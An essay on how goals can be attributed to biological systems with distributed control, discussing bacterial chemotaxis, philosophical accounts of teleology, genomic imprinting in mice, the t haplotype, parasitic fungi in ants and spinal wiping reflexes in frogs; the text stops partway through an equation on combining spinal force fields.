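# Attributing Goals to Systems Whose Control Is Spread over Many Parts and Scales

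## What it means to say that a system has a goal

Goal attribution means saying that a particular system has a particular goal, for example that a bacterium swims in order to reach food or that a missile is pursuing an aircraft. Such statements are based on goal-directedness, a tendency to reach or keep a certain state by varied routes despite disturbance. Philosophers have disagreed since antiquity about what the statements mean and whether they are ever literally true. These questions become harder when control is distributed, so that no single part determines what the whole does. Genes, nerves, the shape of a body, its surroundings and other creatures may each contribute to control, which can make it unclear which system has the goal, what the goal is, and what determines it.

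### A bacterium and its set point

Even a single cell shows the difficulty. *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, swims in fairly straight runs that end in tumbles, and each tumble leaves it pointing in a new, random direction. It can't turn towards food, but it can change how often it tumbles. When receptors on the cell bind attractants, such as the amino acid aspartate, they become less active and the cell tumbles less often. A cell that happens to be heading up a food gradient therefore keeps going for longer than one heading down. Over many runs the cell drifts up the gradient, which biologists call chemotaxis.

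The method would fail in rich surroundings if the receptors simply stayed quiet there. Two enzymes prevent this by adding and removing small chemical tags, methyl groups. In the model that *Bacterial Chemotaxis in a Traveling Wave Attractant Environment* (2025) sets out, one enzyme adds tags only to inactive receptors, the other removes them only from active ones, and every added tag makes a receptor more active. *A Mathematical Description of Bacterial Chemotaxis in Response to Two Stimuli* (2020) condenses the chemistry into a single rule, which with k for the speed of the process reads:

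dm/dt = k(a₀ − a)

Here m is the methylation of the receptors, a is their activity, and a₀ is the set point, the value that the feedback restores.

When the food level jumps and then holds steady, activity drops below a₀, the right-hand side turns positive, m rises, and the extra tags push activity back up. If activity is too high, the same steps run in reverse. While the food level is constant, activity changes only through m, so da/dt = sk(a₀ − a), where s is the positive gain in activity per unit of methylation. The gap between a and a₀ therefore shrinks from either side, and change stops only when a = a₀. Because the rule doesn't include the food level, activity settles at the same value whatever that level is. *Design and Diversity in Bacterial Chemotaxis* reaches the same result without assuming this exact equation. If tagging slows and untagging speeds up as activity rises, the two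 rates match at only one activity, which is the same at every concentration.

The information about food is stored in the methylation level, m, instead. Over the experimental range of concentrations, *Dynamic response phenotypes and model discrimination in systems and synthetic biology* (2025) approximates activity as a function of u·e^(−γm), where u is the attractant concentration and γ is a constant. Activity can return to a₀ only when that product returns to its old value, so doubling the attractant from any starting point in the range raises m by the same amount, (ln 2)/γ. Methylation lags behind changes in the surroundings, so it works as a short memory that lets the receptors detect whether conditions have recently improved. Real cells adapt less exactly than the equation implies. In *Imprecision of Adaptation in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis*, Neumann, Vladimirov and colleagues (2014)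 found that the return to the set point becomes less precise as the attractant concentration rises.

This loop restores receptor activity, but anyone would name food as the cell's goal, so identifying the variable that a system regulates is not enough to identify its goal. In an evenly mixed broth, activity settles at a₀ whether the broth is rich or almost empty, so a cell can be exactly at its set point while it starves. A substance that bound the receptors but had no food value would attract the cell as effectively as a nutritious one.

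### Five accounts of goals

The modern debate begins with *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), in which Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow tried to keep the notion of purpose while dropping the idea of a cause that comes after its effect. They equated teleological behaviour with behaviour controlled by negative feedback, in which the difference between the present state and the final state corrects the movement as it goes. A target-seeking torpedo meets this definition, but a clock does not, because its movement has no final condition to arrive at, even though somebody designed it for a purpose. The account also covers a kind of failure in which feedback with too little damping overshoots, corrects too hard and overshoots further. They compare this with patients with cerebellar disease, whose hand swings more and more widely as a glass of water nears the mouth.

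The feedback account is weakest where it requires behaviour to have "signals from the goal". Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, gives the case of a salmon heading for its natal stream, which has dried up and so can't send a signal. *E. coli* raises a further problem. The error in its feedback loop is a₀ − a, the difference between the set level of receptor activity and the actual level, so the feedback account, read strictly, makes a level of receptor activity the cell's goal.

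Gerd Sommerhoff and Ernest Nagel, writing from the 1950s on, looked at a system's overall pattern of behaviour rather than at a single feedback loop. In *The property of goal-directedness*, Tugby (2024) describes their two marks of a goal, plasticity and persistence. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths. It is persistent if, within some range of disturbances, it makes compensating changes that keep it on course. Nagel's example is the water content of mammalian blood, which stays near 90 per cent because the kidneys remove water and the muscles release it, each at a rate that varies with the concentration of water in the blood.

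A marble in a bowl passes both tests, because it rolls to the bottom from any side and returns after a push. Nagel tried to exclude such cases by also requiring that independent variables govern the system. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, considers three readings of this condition. Requiring two independent variables of any kind admits a pendulum on a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature. If both must be restoring forces, a steel pendulum over a magnet still qualifies, because gravity and magnetism both pull it back. If the restoring forces must also be coordinated, the condition excludes the kidneys and muscles, which respond to the blood but not to each other. Defining a goal as whatever end state interests an observer also fails, since someone may care where the marble stops, and there are surely undiscovered organisms whose goals interest no one. López-Díaz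 and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, raise the same objection using a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell, all of which show stable or recurrent behaviour.

Behaviour can also fit too many goals at once. Tugby discusses Israel Scheffler's example of a cat that crouches at a mousehole from which nothing emerges. Crouching there fits the goal of catching a mouse and the goal of catching a bird equally well. A natural solution is to add a counterfactual condition, that the cat would have chased a mouse if one had appeared. Tugby finds that the obvious ways of writing this condition into a definition either meet counterexamples or become empty. This is much less of a problem for an experimenter, who can release a mouse and see whether the cat chases it.

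According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), accounts based on natural selection usually hold that a trait's function is the effect that explains, through past selection, why the trait exists. Applied to goals, this means that *E. coli* has the goal of reaching food because ancestors whose receptors led them to food left more descendants. This is the answer we expect for the bacterium. The account also gives the expected answer for the salmon, since a dry stream does not change how its ancestors were selected.

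But function and goal can differ. Larry Wright's example is freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water over the day. Experiments with artificial lamps show that the movement keeps the light around them roughly constant, but this is not how it benefits them. Wright thought the benefit was oxygen, and Okasha thinks escape from predators more likely. Selection explains what the behaviour is good for, but it takes an experiment to find out what the behaviour tracks. *Organisational teleology 2.0* (Bich, 2024) cites critics who raise a deeper objection: selection requires individuals that already keep themselves alive and reproduce, so the purposive activity exists before selection can explain it. The biologist Ernst Mayr had tried to place the goal inside the organism, in a genetic programme produced by selection. Okasha doubts that any such programme exists, because gene expression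 often depends on triggers in the environment. If he is right, the genome is one contributor to the control of development and behaviour, and the claim that it contains the goal needs evidence.

Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What Makes Biological Organisation Teleological?*, locate a living thing's goal in its present organisation. They call a structure a constraint if it channels a process without being transformed by it, as an enzyme does with a reaction. Each constraint in a cell depends on others for its production or upkeep, and they depend on it in turn, so the network exists only because of what it does, and its goal is to keep itself in existence. This clearly distinguishes a cell from a torpedo, whose goal belongs to its designer or user. Bich has since conceded that the original version focuses on making and replacing parts and so captures too little of what organisms do. He now grounds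 goals in how an organism regulates its own processes.

Defining a system's goal as whatever keeps it in existence, however, fits poorly with the goals we usually name. Under this definition, a system that fails to reach its goal should cease to exist, but most failures don't have that result. Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, points out that an animal may have the goal of eating an insect, miss it, and live on. The definition may also be too broad. *On the naturalisation of teleology* (2022) argues that it covers non-living processes such as autocatalysis, in which a reaction's product speeds up the reaction.

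Daniel Dennett attributes goals by taking the intentional stance, which means predicting a system by treating it as having beliefs and desires and acting rationally on them. For Dennett, the test is whether the stance is useful. He does not look for a special inner property, and he sees no further question about whether a bird or a bacterium really wants something. This view is attractive for distributed systems because it doesn't require any particular part to hold the goal.

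A description that fits a system's behaviour can still mislead. *Portia* spiders make long detours to reach prey, losing sight of it on the way, and they seem to scan the ground beforehand as if planning a route. Experiments that Okasha reports from Louise Barrett's work show that the spider moves at each moment according to whether there are horizontal lines in its field of view, a much simpler process that happens to trace out the direct path. Explaining the detour by a plan would therefore be wrong. Dennett could reply that the plan would also predict badly once an experimenter rearranged the lines. I think this is a good reply, but it means that fitting the behaviour seen so far is not enough to justify taking the stance, because experiments could still show that its predictions fail.

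### Literal truth, useful fiction or projection

Much of this disagreement is about how literally to take the word "goal". Okasha distinguishes three readings. Saying that a system has a goal may state an objective fact. It may be strictly false but still a valuable heuristic that leads to correct explanations. Or it may be anthropomorphic, a human habit of seeing purpose that science would do better without.

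Okasha thinks the literal reading probably holds for some animals, whose behaviour stems from an inner representation of the goal. Anthony Dickinson's work on rats shows how one might test for this. A rat learns to press a lever for a reward, and the experimenter then uses conditioning to make the reward unattractive. A rat that keeps pressing is acting from habit, whereas one that stops is sensitive to the value of the outcome. Okasha is sceptical about the wider class of supposedly goal-directed processes. The explanations of how a tadpole becomes a frog, how a salamander regrows a limb and how a salmon finds its stream have little in common, and psychologists have found that from an early age people see intention where there is none. These processes may be alike mainly in seeming goal-directed to us. He allows that an inner state that represents the end state and helps to bring it about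 might unite them, if biologists could find one in enough cases.

The heuristic reading is used mainly in evolutionary biology, where researchers say that a swallow migrates because it wants to escape the cold. Okasha defends this practice only if the organism has what he calls unity of purpose, meaning that its traits work towards one overall goal. An ant infected with a liver fluke lacks this unity. Every evening it climbs a blade of grass and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it, which the parasite needs to complete its life cycle. Each of the ant's behaviours can be explained separately, but because its foraging serves the ant while its climbing serves the fluke, a biologist who treats the ant as one agent with one goal will misunderstand the climb.

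### Markers and mistakes

The gap between receptor activity and food is ordinary. In *Mistakes in action*, Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) argue that goal-directed actions start or stop in response to a marker, a physical sign of the thing that matters, rather than the thing itself. Blood platelets, for example, have no receptor for injury. They respond to collagen, a protein that injury exposes to them, and specifically to a repeated triplet of amino acids on it. Meals also end in response to markers, such as a stretched stomach. Nutrients take hours to reach the tissues, so an animal that ate until its tissues had enough would grossly overeat.

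Under their definition, x is a marker for y, relative to an organism, a goal and an environment, if four conditions hold: the organism's behaviour is directed towards y in pursuit of the goal; x is not identical with y; x is either a feature of y or systematically associated with it; and the organism could use x to achieve the goal. "Organism" here also covers parts of organisms, such as the clotting system, and collectives, such as colonies. For *E. coli*, the attractant at the receptors is the marker and nourishment is the goal. Receptor activity is an internal quantity that the cell uses in responding to the marker, and is distinct from both the marker and the goal.

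A system can act mistakenly because the marker it responds to can occur without the thing it usually indicates. The same collagen triplets on a fatty plaque can set off a clot in an uninjured artery, and the clot may block it. A Venus flytrap attracts flies with an odour like that of food. These mistakes help to distinguish between candidate goals. If the goal of clotting were merely to respond to collagen, the clot on the plaque would be a success.

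But calling the clot a mistake already assumes that clotting is for preventing dangerous blood loss, so the argument does not identify the goal from scratch. Hill and colleagues start from the premise that such survival goals exist. That premise is hard to dispute for blood, but when a system has no clear survival interest, an observer who calls an ill-fitting result a "mistake" may only be protecting a favourite hypothesis about the goal.

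### Five questions to ask of a case

None of these accounts gives a complete test, but each points to something worth checking. The list below combines these checks, but it is not a method proposed in any of the accounts. The evidence in a given case will usually bear on only some of the items.

1. Which system is meant? The ant alone and the ant with its fluke are different candidates, and the climb makes sense for only one of them. Fulda describes a view on which even the bacterium's purposiveness belongs to the cell and its surroundings taken together.

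2. Which goal, stated so that behaviour could refute it? "*E. coli* seeks what is good for it" survives almost any observation. "*E. coli* climbs gradients of nourishing substances and ignores useless ones" does not, since an attractant without food value would count against it.

3. Does pursuit survive disturbance? Persistence and plasticity are still the best evidence to look for, although the marble shows that they are not enough. It matters what the disturbance was and how far the system could be pushed before it failed.

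4. Which part sets the goal? A goal-setting part is one whose alteration changes which end state the system seeks, and not merely how well it gets there. The set point a₀ is a tempting candidate in *E. coli* and probably the wrong one. A modest change in a₀ alters how often the cell tumbles in steady conditions, while the cell still drifts towards the same chemicals. A change in what the receptors bind can alter the destination.

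5. Does treating the whole as an agent predict the results of interventions better than describing the parts?

The fourth question requires a distinction between level and scale. A level is a kind of component at which a goal might be set: genes, nerves, body form or surroundings. A scale is a size, such as that of a molecule, a cell, a body or a colony. Genes and receptor proteins are both molecular in scale, but changing the genes is a different intervention from changing the proteins already in the cell. Surroundings are a level but have no single scale, since they include both the sugar beside a bacterium and the field around an ant. Evidence that large-scale behaviour is orderly therefore does not show at which level its goal is set.

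On the fifth question, Fulda argues for the agent's side using the example of a bacterium in a glucose gradient. He says a mechanistic explanation covers the pathway that operated, but doesn't account for the fact that the cell would have used another response from its repertoire if that pathway had failed or conditions had differed. This is a claim about interventions, so experiments can test it. For the feedback loop in *E. coli*, an explanation in terms of the parts works very well. The equation predicts the return to a₀ in a uniform broth, and the receptor chemistry predicts the pull of a useless attractant, where "it wants food" leads to the wrong prediction. Attributing a goal is more useful where different mechanisms produce the same pattern. A cheetah chasing a gazelle and an amoeba chasing a paramecium share almost no machinery, yet in both cases the prey's next turn is a good predictor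 of the hunter's. Whether that makes every organism an agent is a separate dispute, and there are formal measures intended to quantify how much a goal explains.

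## Mouse genes that pull growth in opposite directions

Most mammalian genes are active in both copies, one from the mother and one from the father. In a small minority, only one copy is active, and which one depends on the parent it came from. Biologists call this genomic imprinting because, as Haig explained in *Genomic Imprinting* (2002), the mother's ovary or the father's testes mark the DNA in a way that affects what the gene does in the next generation. The marks are temporary, so a male whose copy of a gene is silent because it came from his mother can pass on that same copy in an active state.

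Imprinting suggests that selection can favour different outcomes for different genes in the same body, which is a problem for the view that an animal's goals are set in its genes. The best-studied example is the growth of mice before birth.

### Deleting Igf2 and Igf2r

The gene *Igf2* codes for IGF-II, a protein that promotes fetal growth, mainly by binding to the receptor IGF1R. Another gene, *Igf2r*, slows growth by coding for a different receptor, IGF2R, which removes IGF-II from circulation so that cells can break it down. In mouse embryos, *Igf2* is active only on the chromosome inherited from the father, and *Igf2r* only on the one inherited from the mother.

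*Parental imprinting of the mouse insulin-like growth factor II gene* (1991) reported that mouse pups with a disrupted copy of *Igf2* were small if they inherited it from their father but normal if they inherited it from their mother. Pups with two disrupted copies looked the same as those with only the father's copy disrupted, so the mother's copy evidently contributed nothing, except in two tissues in and around the brain where both copies were active. Lau, Stewart and colleagues (1994), in *Loss of the imprinted IGF2/cation-independent mannose 6-phosphate receptor*, found the reverse for *Igf2r*. Mice that inherited a broken copy from their father developed normally, but those that inherited it from their mother were 25 to 30 per cent larger than their siblings, and most died around birth with heart defects.

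The database Mouse Genome Informatics, in *Phenotypes associated with this allele*, gives birth weights for mice with one or both deletions:

| Copies deleted | Birth weight (normal = 100) |
|---|---|
| Father's *Igf2* | 61.5 |
| Mother's *Igf2r* | 140 |
| Father's *Igf2* and mother's *Igf2r* | 73.8 |
| Father's copies of both genes | 61.5 |
| Mother's copies of both genes | 140 |

The mice in the last three rows all have one working copy of each gene. The heaviest weigh more than twice as much as the lightest, although by the ordinary rules of genetics they should all weigh the same.

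Ludwig, Eggenschwiler and colleagues (1996), in *Mouse mutants lacking the type 2 IGF receptor (IGF2R) are rescued*, tested why mice without *Igf2r* die. They suspected that IGF-II builds up and overstimulates IGF1R. If so, removing either IGF-II or IGF1R should save the mice, and it did. Filson, Louvi and colleagues (1993), in *Rescue of the T-associated maternal effect in mice carrying null mutations*, had already found that some embryos with a larger deletion that included *Igf2r* survived to birth if they also lacked IGF-II.

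However, mice without either gene product survive but weigh only about three quarters of normal, so the two deletions do not simply cancel out. These mice are still heavier than mice that lack IGF-II alone. Leftover IGF-II can't be the reason, because Mouse Genome Informatics reports the same 73.8 per cent of normal weight for such mice with no working copy of *Igf2* at all. IGF2R must therefore also affect growth in some other way. One candidate is its second function, carrying enzymes to the compartments where cells digest waste.

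These experiments also do not show that the fetus regulates its growth to reach a target weight. A fetus without *Igf2* does not make up the lost growth in another way, and after birth it grows at about the usual rate and stays small. Normal birth weight looks more like a balance between opposing influences than a set point. But deleting a gene is a drastic intervention, and a milder disturbance, such as a few days of poor nutrition, might reveal compensation that a deletion would hide.

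### Kinship theory

Imprinting silences one copy of a gene, which leaves an animal without a spare if the other copy is defective. Haig (1997), in *Parental antagonism, relatedness asymmetries, and genomic imprinting*, explained why selection might favour imprinting anyway by working out relatedness separately for the two copies. A mother's later offspring has an even chance of carrying any given gene copy that she passed to the present one. If the later offspring has a different father, it has almost no chance of carrying the copy that came from the present one's father. Taking more from the mother, which leaves less for her later offspring, therefore harms the spread of the maternal copy more than that of the paternal copy.

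Kennedy and Higginson (2025), in *Brinkmanship in intragenomic conflict*, put numbers on the disagreement. In their model a mother has a fixed resource, of which the present offspring gets a share y and the next one gets the rest. Returns diminish, so that a share y adds 1 − (1 − y)² to an offspring's fitness. If r is a gene copy's relatedness to the next offspring, the best share for that copy is the one that maximises

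1 − (1 − y)² + r(1 − y²)

The first part is the present offspring's gain and the second is the next one's, multiplied by r. The sum is largest when 2(1 − y) = 2ry, which gives y = 1/(1 + r). For the mother's copy r is ½, so the best share is two thirds. For the father's copy r is 0 if the next father is always a different male, so the best share is all of it. If the same male fathers both, r is ½ for both copies and the conflict disappears.

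This explains why the favoured amounts differ, but not why one copy of *Igf2* is completely silent. The usual explanation is the "loudest voice prevails" principle. Suppose selection favours a lower total output of IGF-II for mother-derived copies than for father-derived ones. Whenever the output of father-derived copies rises, selection lowers the output of mother-derived copies to compensate, until it reaches zero. The output of father-derived copies can then evolve to the total that selection favours for them. *Igf2r* inhibits growth, so selection favours a higher total output for mother-derived copies, and the father's copy falls silent.

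The principle covers one gene at a time and can't predict how large the fetus will be, since many genes affect size. Kennedy and Higginson model the wider conflict between mother-derived and father-derived genes as a contest in which either side can push harder, but at greater risk of damaging the body they share. If each offspring has a different father, their equations give the present offspring 80 per cent of the resource when its death would free nothing for the next, and 75 per cent when its death would free everything. Neither figure is the best share for either side, so an observer who treated the fetus as a single agent would infer a goal that selection doesn't favour for either set of genes. The model itself makes a similar assumption at a smaller scale, because it treats all the mother-derived genes as one agent and all the father-derived genes as another.

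### The evidence for and against

Kinship theory predicts that active paternal copies tend to promote growth and active maternal copies tend to restrain it. *Igf2* and *Igf2r* fit this prediction, and *Maternal-fetal conflict and the timing of birth* (2025) describes the same tendency among the roughly 120 imprinted genes known in humans. Direct opposition between two genes is much rarer, and *Antagonistic roles in fetal development and adult physiology* presents *Grb10* and *Dlk1* as only the second clear pair. Haig reviewed four groups of imprinted genes in *Genomic imprinting and kinship* (2004). He found that the growth effects in the groups around *Igf2* and *Igf2r* agreed with his theory, but that both groups also contained genes whose effects the theory had not explained. He also had no single explanation for the varied effects of imprinted genes on white fat.

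If conflict over a mother's resources drives imprinting, other animals that evolve a placenta should evolve imprinting too. An early search in a placental lizard found that both copies of the genes imprinted in mammals were active. Zhang, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Independent origin of genomic imprinting in placental fish*, studied *Poeciliopsis prolifica*, a small livebearer whose young weigh seven times as much at birth as the egg did at fertilisation. They crossed two inbred lines in both directions to separate the effect of parental origin from differences between the lines, and found strong evidence of imprinting in 84 protein-coding genes in the placenta. Two of these genes are neighbours, *dpp4*, which is active mainly from the father, and *gcga*, which is active mainly from the mother. In mammals, the product of *gcga* limits the transport of nutrients to the fetus, and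 the product of *dpp4* inactivates it. This matches kinship theory's prediction, although Zhang and colleagues infer the genes' roles in the fish from mammals and have not yet tested them by deletion.

Mating habits allow another test of the theory. Ashbrook and Hager (2013), in *Empirical testing of hypotheses about the evolution of genomic imprinting in mammals*, discuss crosses between two species of deer mouse, one largely monogamous and the other not. The growth of the hybrids depended on which species the father came from, as the theory predicts. But the monogamous species had kept its imprinting at the genes examined, which the theory does not explain. Selection may have been too weak to remove the inherited imprinting, or the mice may be less monogamous than they seem. Both explanations are plausible, but they make the theory harder to refute.

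The main rival to kinship theory explains imprinting by cooperation between mother and offspring instead of conflict. Wolf and Hager (2006), in *A Maternal–Offspring Coadaptation Theory for the Evolution of Genomic Imprinting*, note that offspring often do best when their traits match their mother's, as when a pup's begging suits the way she feeds it. The pup's maternal copy of a gene is certain to be present in the mother, but its paternal copy comes from a male who may be very different. Using only the maternal copy therefore improves the match, and in their model complete imprinting doubles the genetic covariance between mother and offspring. This could explain why maternally active genes are so common in the mouse placenta. Wolf and Hager accept that conflict may explain the two growth genes, *Igf2* and *Igf2r*. In a later dispute over *Grb10*, Úbeda and Gardner (2015) denied in *Mother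 and Offspring in Conflict* that the gene is evidence for coadaptation over kinship theory. Wolf, Cowley and Ward replied in *Coadaptation between Mother and Offspring* (2015) that kinship theory can be right about many genes without being the default for all of them.

### The t haplotype

Imprinted genes have opposing effects on how the body treats relatives. The t haplotype, a long stretch of mouse chromosome 17 inherited as a block, instead spreads at the expense of the other chromosome in its pair. A male with one t haplotype passes it to 90 per cent or more of his offspring, instead of the usual half.

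The t haplotype's "distorter" genes have products that spread through the connected cells that will become sperm and impair swimming in all of them. Its "responder" gene has a product that stays in the cell that made it and counteracts the damage there. As a result, only sperm with the t haplotype swim well.

Many versions of the t haplotype include a mutation that kills embryos with two copies. If a male passes t to 95 per cent of his offspring and mates with a female who carries the same version and passes it to half of hers, about 47 per cent of their embryos will die. Males that survive with two different versions are sterile. The haplotype persists because its advantage in sperm offsets these losses.

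### Unity of purpose

Under Okasha's condition of unity of purpose, an organism's traits should work towards one overall goal before a biologist treats it as an agent. A male mouse's legs, liver and eyes all help it survive and reproduce, but the crippling of half its sperm does not, and biologists can't explain that as something the mouse does for its own benefit. Most genes don't cause such conflicts because each copy has the same chance of entering a sperm or egg. When the chances are equal, a gene usually spreads only by helping the whole animal to reproduce.

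The biologists David Queller and Joan Strassmann proposed in 2009 that a group of living things should count as an organism to the extent that its parts cooperate a great deal and conflict very little. They rate cooperation and conflict separately because parts that barely interact have little conflict but do not make an organism. They consider actual conflict rather than potential conflict. An ordinary mouse scores very well despite its imprinted genes, and some insect colonies come close.

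But an overall grade can mislead about a particular trait. The cells of a fetal mouse cooperate in nearly everything, yet some of its genes increase the amount it takes from its mother while others reduce it. "The mouse is trying to escape the cat" is therefore a much better-founded claim than "the fetus is trying to reach a certain size," even when both are about the same animal.

### Do genes have goals of their own?

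If the body lacks a single goal in such cases, the genes may seem to have goals instead. According to the selection account of goals, the t haplotype would have the goal of spreading, since it exists today only because its ancestors spread. Richard Dawkins made this way of thinking famous in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). He called a gene selfish if its effects improve its own chances of being copied at the expense of its rivals. He did not claim that genes have motives, and he insisted that such language must always translate back into ordinary statements about selection. He defended it on the grounds that bodies die while genes persist as copies, and that asking what a gene gains helps explain things, such as the t haplotype, that look absurd when we ask what the animal gains.

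Critics reply that the history of selection fully explains these genes' effects. Variants with a certain effect left more copies, and saying that they were trying to do so adds nothing. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has warned that stories about genes with agendas are more psychologically appealing than their scientific value justifies.

Experiments can help to decide between these views, because a system with the goal of spreading should change its behaviour when that behaviour stops helping it spread. The t haplotype does not adjust in this way. In the 1980s the geneticist Mary Lyon worked out that distorters act on a responder whether it is on the same chromosome or on the other one of the pair. If a male has distorters on one chromosome and the responder on the other, the responder's chromosome is passed on more often, so the distorters reduce the transmission of the chromosome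 that carries them. Imprinting is just as inflexible. In a highly inbred laboratory strain, siblings are almost genetically identical, so taking resources from them would not help the father's copy of *Igf2* spread, yet that copy remains active and the mother's remains silent.

Dawkins could fairly answer that selection shapes genes over many generations and can't prepare them for a geneticist's crosses. But then the adjusting happens in the population over time, not in the gene. A gene can be selected because it spreads without having spreading as a goal, in the sense of "goal" that requires persistence and plasticity. The gene's-eye view is still useful because it helps biologists decide which effects to look for, and it was a reason to look for imprinting in a fish.

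### An ant that climbs for a fungus

Dawkins went further in *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), arguing that a gene's effects extend beyond the body of the animal that carries it. A beaver's dam is as much an effect of the beaver's genes as its teeth are. A gene can even affect the behaviour of another organism, as with the fluke that makes infected ants climb blades of grass.

The fungus *Ophiocordyceps unilateralis* is a better-studied case. In Thailand it infects carpenter ants that live high in the trees. An infected ant comes down, climbs a sapling, bites into the underside of a leaf and dies there with its jaws locked. The fungus then grows a stalk from the body and drops its spores on the forest floor. In 2009 Sandra Andersen, David Hughes and colleagues reported that the dead ants hung about 25 centimetres above the ground, mostly on the northern side of the plant, where the temperature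 and humidity suited the fungus. When the researchers moved bodies elsewhere, the fungus did worse.

Biting the leaf doesn't help the ant, so it makes sense only if the system includes the fungus. It is less clear where in that system control lies. Using microscopy, Hughes's group later found fungal cells throughout the ant's body, wrapped around its muscle fibres, but none inside its brain. The fungus may act on the brain from outside through chemicals, or partly on the muscles directly. Either way, the climb also depends on the ant's legs and nerves and on the light or moisture around it.

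The relocation experiment shows that the height benefits the fungus, but not that the infected ant seeks that height, because the ants were already dead when the researchers moved them. To test for a goal, researchers would have to lift a living, infected ant off its sapling, or strip the leaves at 25 centimetres, and see whether the ant reaches a similar spot by another route.

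## A frog that wipes its skin without a brain

In 1853 the German physiologist Eduard Pflüger tested whether decapitated frogs would find another way to remove acid from their skin when he took away the usual one. A frog can survive for some time without its brain, and its spinal cord still connects skin to muscle, so the experiment shows how much of a purposeful-looking action remains without the organ we usually credit with purposes.

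### Pflüger and Lotze

*The Curious Case of the Decapitated Frog* (Klein, 2016) describes the procedure that later textbooks taught. The experimenter hangs a brainless frog from a hook and touches its thigh with paper dipped in acetic acid, and the frog wipes the acid away with a foot. The experimenter rinses the frog, waits five minutes, cuts off the foot it used and applies the acid again. The frog typically wipes with the other foot or rubs its thigh against a nearby surface, rather than waving the stump.

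Physiologists such as Marshall Hall already explained the first wipe as a reflex, in which a signal runs from the skin to the spinal cord and back out to the muscles. Pflüger did not think this could explain why the frog switched feet. The frog had found a new means to the same end, and when an intact animal does this, people usually take it as a sign of consciousness. He concluded that the spinal cord produces a consciousness of its own.

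The philosopher and psychologist Rudolph Lotze replied that the frog's nervous system had learned these responses while the frog still had a brain. A well-practised response can be complex and still run mechanically. But brainless frogs also cope with situations they have probably never met. If an experimenter lays one on its back, holds a leg straight up and puts acid on it, the frog raises its other leg to the same odd position and wipes. Lotze could say that the frog had learned a general skill rather than a list of movements, but he would then have to explain how a spinal cord applies that skill to a new case, which is close to the original question.

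Early experimenters often failed to record how much of the brain they had removed, which greatly affects what a frog can do. When Friedrich Goltz irritated the hind legs of frogs that had lost only their cerebral hemispheres, they hopped towards a window and found a way around a barrier, even after he moved it. T. H. Huxley reported that frogs can't balance without the optic lobes or jump without the cerebellum. A frog can't breathe unaided or turn over from its back if its spinal cord is cut below the medulla, the lowest part of the brain. Yet William Rutherford reported in 1871 that even these frogs find another way to wipe their skin when they lose the preferred foot. This change of foot is therefore evidence about the spinal cord, unlike the detours of Goltz's frogs, which still had part of their brain.

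George Henry Lewes, Pflüger's main ally in Britain, cut the cord of an otherwise intact frog about halfway down its back. When he irritated the front of the body, the front legs crawled away, dragging the hind legs. When he put acid on the hind legs, they tried to crawl while the front legs lay still. Lewes argued that if lying still proves that the hind legs have lost their will, it proves the same about the front legs. He preferred to say that each segment has its own centre of volition. Even without that conclusion, "the frog is trying to crawl away" is a poor description of this animal, because each half responds to its own irritation without help from the other.

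Huxley accepted that brainless frogs behave purposively but denied that such behaviour is evidence of consciousness, even in people. William James thought the two sides could go on answering each other forever. Klein argues that no experiment settled the matter, and that physiologists sided with Huxley because the search for reflex mechanisms was productive. It is easier to study whether the wipe has a goal, because that depends on what the frog does when conditions change and on which parts determine where its foot goes.

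### How the foot finds the acid

In 1980 Fukson, Berkinblit and Feldman tested whether the spinal cord takes into account the position of the frog's limbs. They used frogs whose spinal cord had been cut high up, put an irritant on the foreleg, and varied the angle of the foreleg to the body. *Three-dimensional kinematic analysis of frog hindlimb movement in reflex wiping* (Sergio and Ostry, 1993) reports that the frogs could still remove the irritant. If each patch of skin triggered one fixed movement, the hind foot would have gone to the same place whatever the foreleg's angle. The spinal cord must therefore combine signals from the skin with information about how the limbs are arranged.

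The brain seems to add little to the basic movement. Giszter, McIntyre and Bizzi (1989), in *Kinematic strategies and sensorimotor transformations in the wiping movements of frogs*, filmed frogs with and without a connection between the brain and spinal cord, and found that wipes to the back had essentially the same form in both.

Sergio and Ostry measured how well the spinal cord aims the foot. They cut the cords of seven bullfrogs, let them recover for a day or two, and placed tiny pieces of acid-soaked paper at eight positions on their backs. They used infrared markers to record the leg's position 400 times a second. The nearer the paper was to the head, the further forward the frog placed its foot. Moving the paper sideways made no consistent difference to where the tip of the foot went, but the frogs still removed the paper because it met a different part of their long feet. The cord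 therefore aims only along the length of the body, and the shape of the foot makes sideways aiming unnecessary. Someone who recorded only the successes would wrongly think that the cord aims in both directions.

It is less clear how much a frog varies the movement of a single leg. Berkinblit and his colleagues had reported that the leg can take several configurations with the foot in the same place, but Sergio and Ostry found little variation in the joint angles. A frog may be much better at switching feet than at finding new ways to use one foot.

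### Postures stored as forces

Emilio Bizzi, Simon Giszter and their colleagues looked for the circuits behind such movements by stimulating the spinal cord directly. *Modular organization of motor behavior in the frog's spinal cord* (1995) describes their experiments on 250 frogs. They fixed a frog's ankle to a force sensor, passed a tiny current into one spot in the lower cord, and recorded the strength and direction of the force at the ankle. They then moved the ankle and stimulated the same spot again, covering nine to sixteen positions. Together the measurements form a force field, a map of how hard and in which direction the leg pushes from each position.

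In 80 per cent of cases, the forces converged on a single point where the force was zero. A leg that is free to move should come to rest at this equilibrium point, wherever it starts. Giszter, Mussa-Ivaldi and Bizzi (1993) tested this in *Convergent force fields organized in the frog's spinal cord* by releasing the leg. In 75 per cent of trials, the ankle followed the path predicted from the forces measured while it was clamped. Similar force fields occurred in the frogs' natural behaviour.

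The simplest convergent field works like a spring:

F = −k(x − x₀)

Here x is the position of the ankle, x₀ is the equilibrium point and k is the stiffness. The equation has the same form as the rule that returns a bacterium's receptors to their set point, so a convergent field looks like a stored end state.

Mussa-Ivaldi, Giszter and Bizzi (1994), in *Linear combinations of primitives in vertebrate motor control*, then stimulated two spots, A and B, at the same time. The force at each position was roughly the sum of the forces that the spots produced separately. The predicted and measured fields had a correlation above 0.9 in 87.8 per cent of cases. For two spring-like fields, the total force is zero at

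x = (k_A x_A + k_B x_B)/(k_A + k_B)

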